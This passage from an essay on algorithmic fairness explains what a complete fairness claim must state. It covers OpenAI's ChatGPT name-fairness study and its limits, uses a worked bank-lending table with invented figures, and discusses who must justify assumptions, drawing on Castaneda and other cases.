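A developer's own research report can be much more specific. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) compared the chatbot's answers to the same requests from users with different names. It found that answers were equally good overall for users whose names suggest different genders, races or ethnicities. When a name did change the answer, the difference reflected a harmful stereotype in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

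The main finding includes the groups and a criterion, which resembles Independence but compares the quality of answers instead of how often the answer is yes. It doesn't include a threshold below which a difference counts as none. Other parts of the report narrow the claim considerably. The study was mostly about conversations in English, two genders, four racial or ethnic groups and names common in the United States. Another language model judged which differences were stereotypes, and OpenAI compared its judgements with those of people. This model's judgements serve as labels, so the figure of 1 per cent is only as accurate as they are. The models in the study ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released many others. Someone who repeats the main finding today as a statement about ChatGPT is applying it to models that the study didn't cover.

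### The parts of a complete claim

A reader can check a fairness claim only if it supplies everything that could change the verdict:

- **The predictor**, with its version and cut-off, and its prompt if it is a language model. Retraining on the same data can change the gap between groups.
- **The population and period.** In Hazelwood, adding or removing one city moved the shortfall from under two standard deviations to over six.
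- **The groups**, including any overlaps that someone tested, such as older women.
- **The criterion and tolerance**, and whether the ratio compares acceptances or refusals.
- **The labels** and what the developer takes them to measure. Predictors of arrest and of offending can have the same code.
- **The sampling**, meaning who picked the records and how. Without this, nobody can tell whether a margin of error is justified.
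- **The duration**, with the changes that would end the claim sooner.

Suppose the bank has announced that its lending program is fair to women. Here is the same claim with invented figures and all the parts filled in:

| Part | The bank's statement |
|---|---|
| Predictor | Version 7 of the lending program, with a cut-off of 0.6 and no changes by loan officers |
| Population and period | The 50,000 people who applied to this bank between October 2024 and September 2025 |
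| Groups | Women and men, without a breakdown by age or ethnicity |
| Criteria and tolerances | Independence: neither sex's approval rate is below 0.8 of the other's. Sufficiency, for approved applicants only: repayment rates differ by no more than 5 percentage points |
| Labels | "Repaid" means never 90 days behind in the first twelve months, which the bank takes as a sign that the borrower could afford the loan |
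| Sampling | An outside auditor picked 2,000 women and 2,000 men at random from the complete file |
| Approval | 47 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.94 (90 per cent interval: 0.89 to 0.99) |
| Repayment | 90 per cent of approved women and 89 per cent of approved men, a difference of 1 point (90 per cent interval: −1 to 3) |
| Duration | Until December 2027, unless the bank retrains the program or its applicants' incomes change markedly, with a new check every quarter |

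Most of these entries are facts about the past that an auditor with the file could confirm. The bank also makes two modelling assumptions: that a year without serious arrears is a sign that a loan was affordable, and that the result will last until December 2027. A critic can challenge either assumption without disputing the arithmetic.

The table also shows that the bank makes no claim about Separation, because it has no repayment records for the people it refused. Among applicants who would have repaid, the bank may still refuse women more often than men. The table doesn't show how the bank treats 70-year-old women.

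### Whether "assumption" is an excuse

If fairness is an assumption about data, a developer might answer every complaint by blaming the data. For example, a vendor might sell a hiring program as fair for applicants like those in its tests. If a customer then finds that the program rejects women twice as often as men, the vendor could reply that the program is not at fault because these applicants were different from those it assumed.

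Derr and Williamson rule out this reply because they hold that anyone who makes such an assumption must justify it in each case with reasons from outside mathematics. The designers of the hospital software assumed, in effect, that a patient's costs measure the patient's need for care. They would have had to defend this with claims about patients and hospitals, not by pointing out that costs are easy to record and predict. Anyone who knew that Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill White patients could have refuted that defence.

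This demand is right but incomplete, because Derr and Williamson do not say who must give the reasons or what follows if nobody does. *Castaneda* offers a workable answer. Once Partida had proved the shortfall, the State had to explain it. The State suggested that schooling might account for it, but never called the commissioners to testify, though only they could say how they had chosen. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to assume an innocent explanation for which the State had offered no evidence.

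By the same principle, whoever relies on an assumption and is best placed to test it should have to defend it. The hiring program's vendor chose the label and the test data, so it has to answer for both. The employer knows who applies for its jobs, so it should have checked whether those applicants resemble the people in the tests. If the vendor never said who those people were, the employer could not have checked, and the vendor is responsible for that too.

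Calling fairness a property of the algorithm gives developers a different excuse. A vendor can produce a certificate and treat the matter as closed. Narayanan notes that employers already use automated screening as a legal defence. A bare claim of fairness suits this purpose better than a complete one because it leaves out what evidence would prove it false.

The US government's current position makes the worry more serious. If a complainant has to show that an employer meant to discriminate, an employer that wrote down its assumptions and then ignored evidence against them has created a record that others can use against it. An employer can avoid creating that record by never examining its assumptions. Disparate-impact liability counters this incentive, because an employer that did not examine them can still lose.

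A developer can also state every part of a claim and still make bad choices. The bank could set its tolerance at 0.5, or list only the groups it already knows it treats well. It therefore needs to give its reasons for choosing those groups, criteria and tolerances. "We chose 0.8 because federal guidelines use it" would be a poor reason, since those guidelines are about jobs and the agencies that issued them meant the figure as a practical guide for enforcement officers. The bank would have to explain why women who apply for credit should accept an approval rate as low as four fifths of men's.
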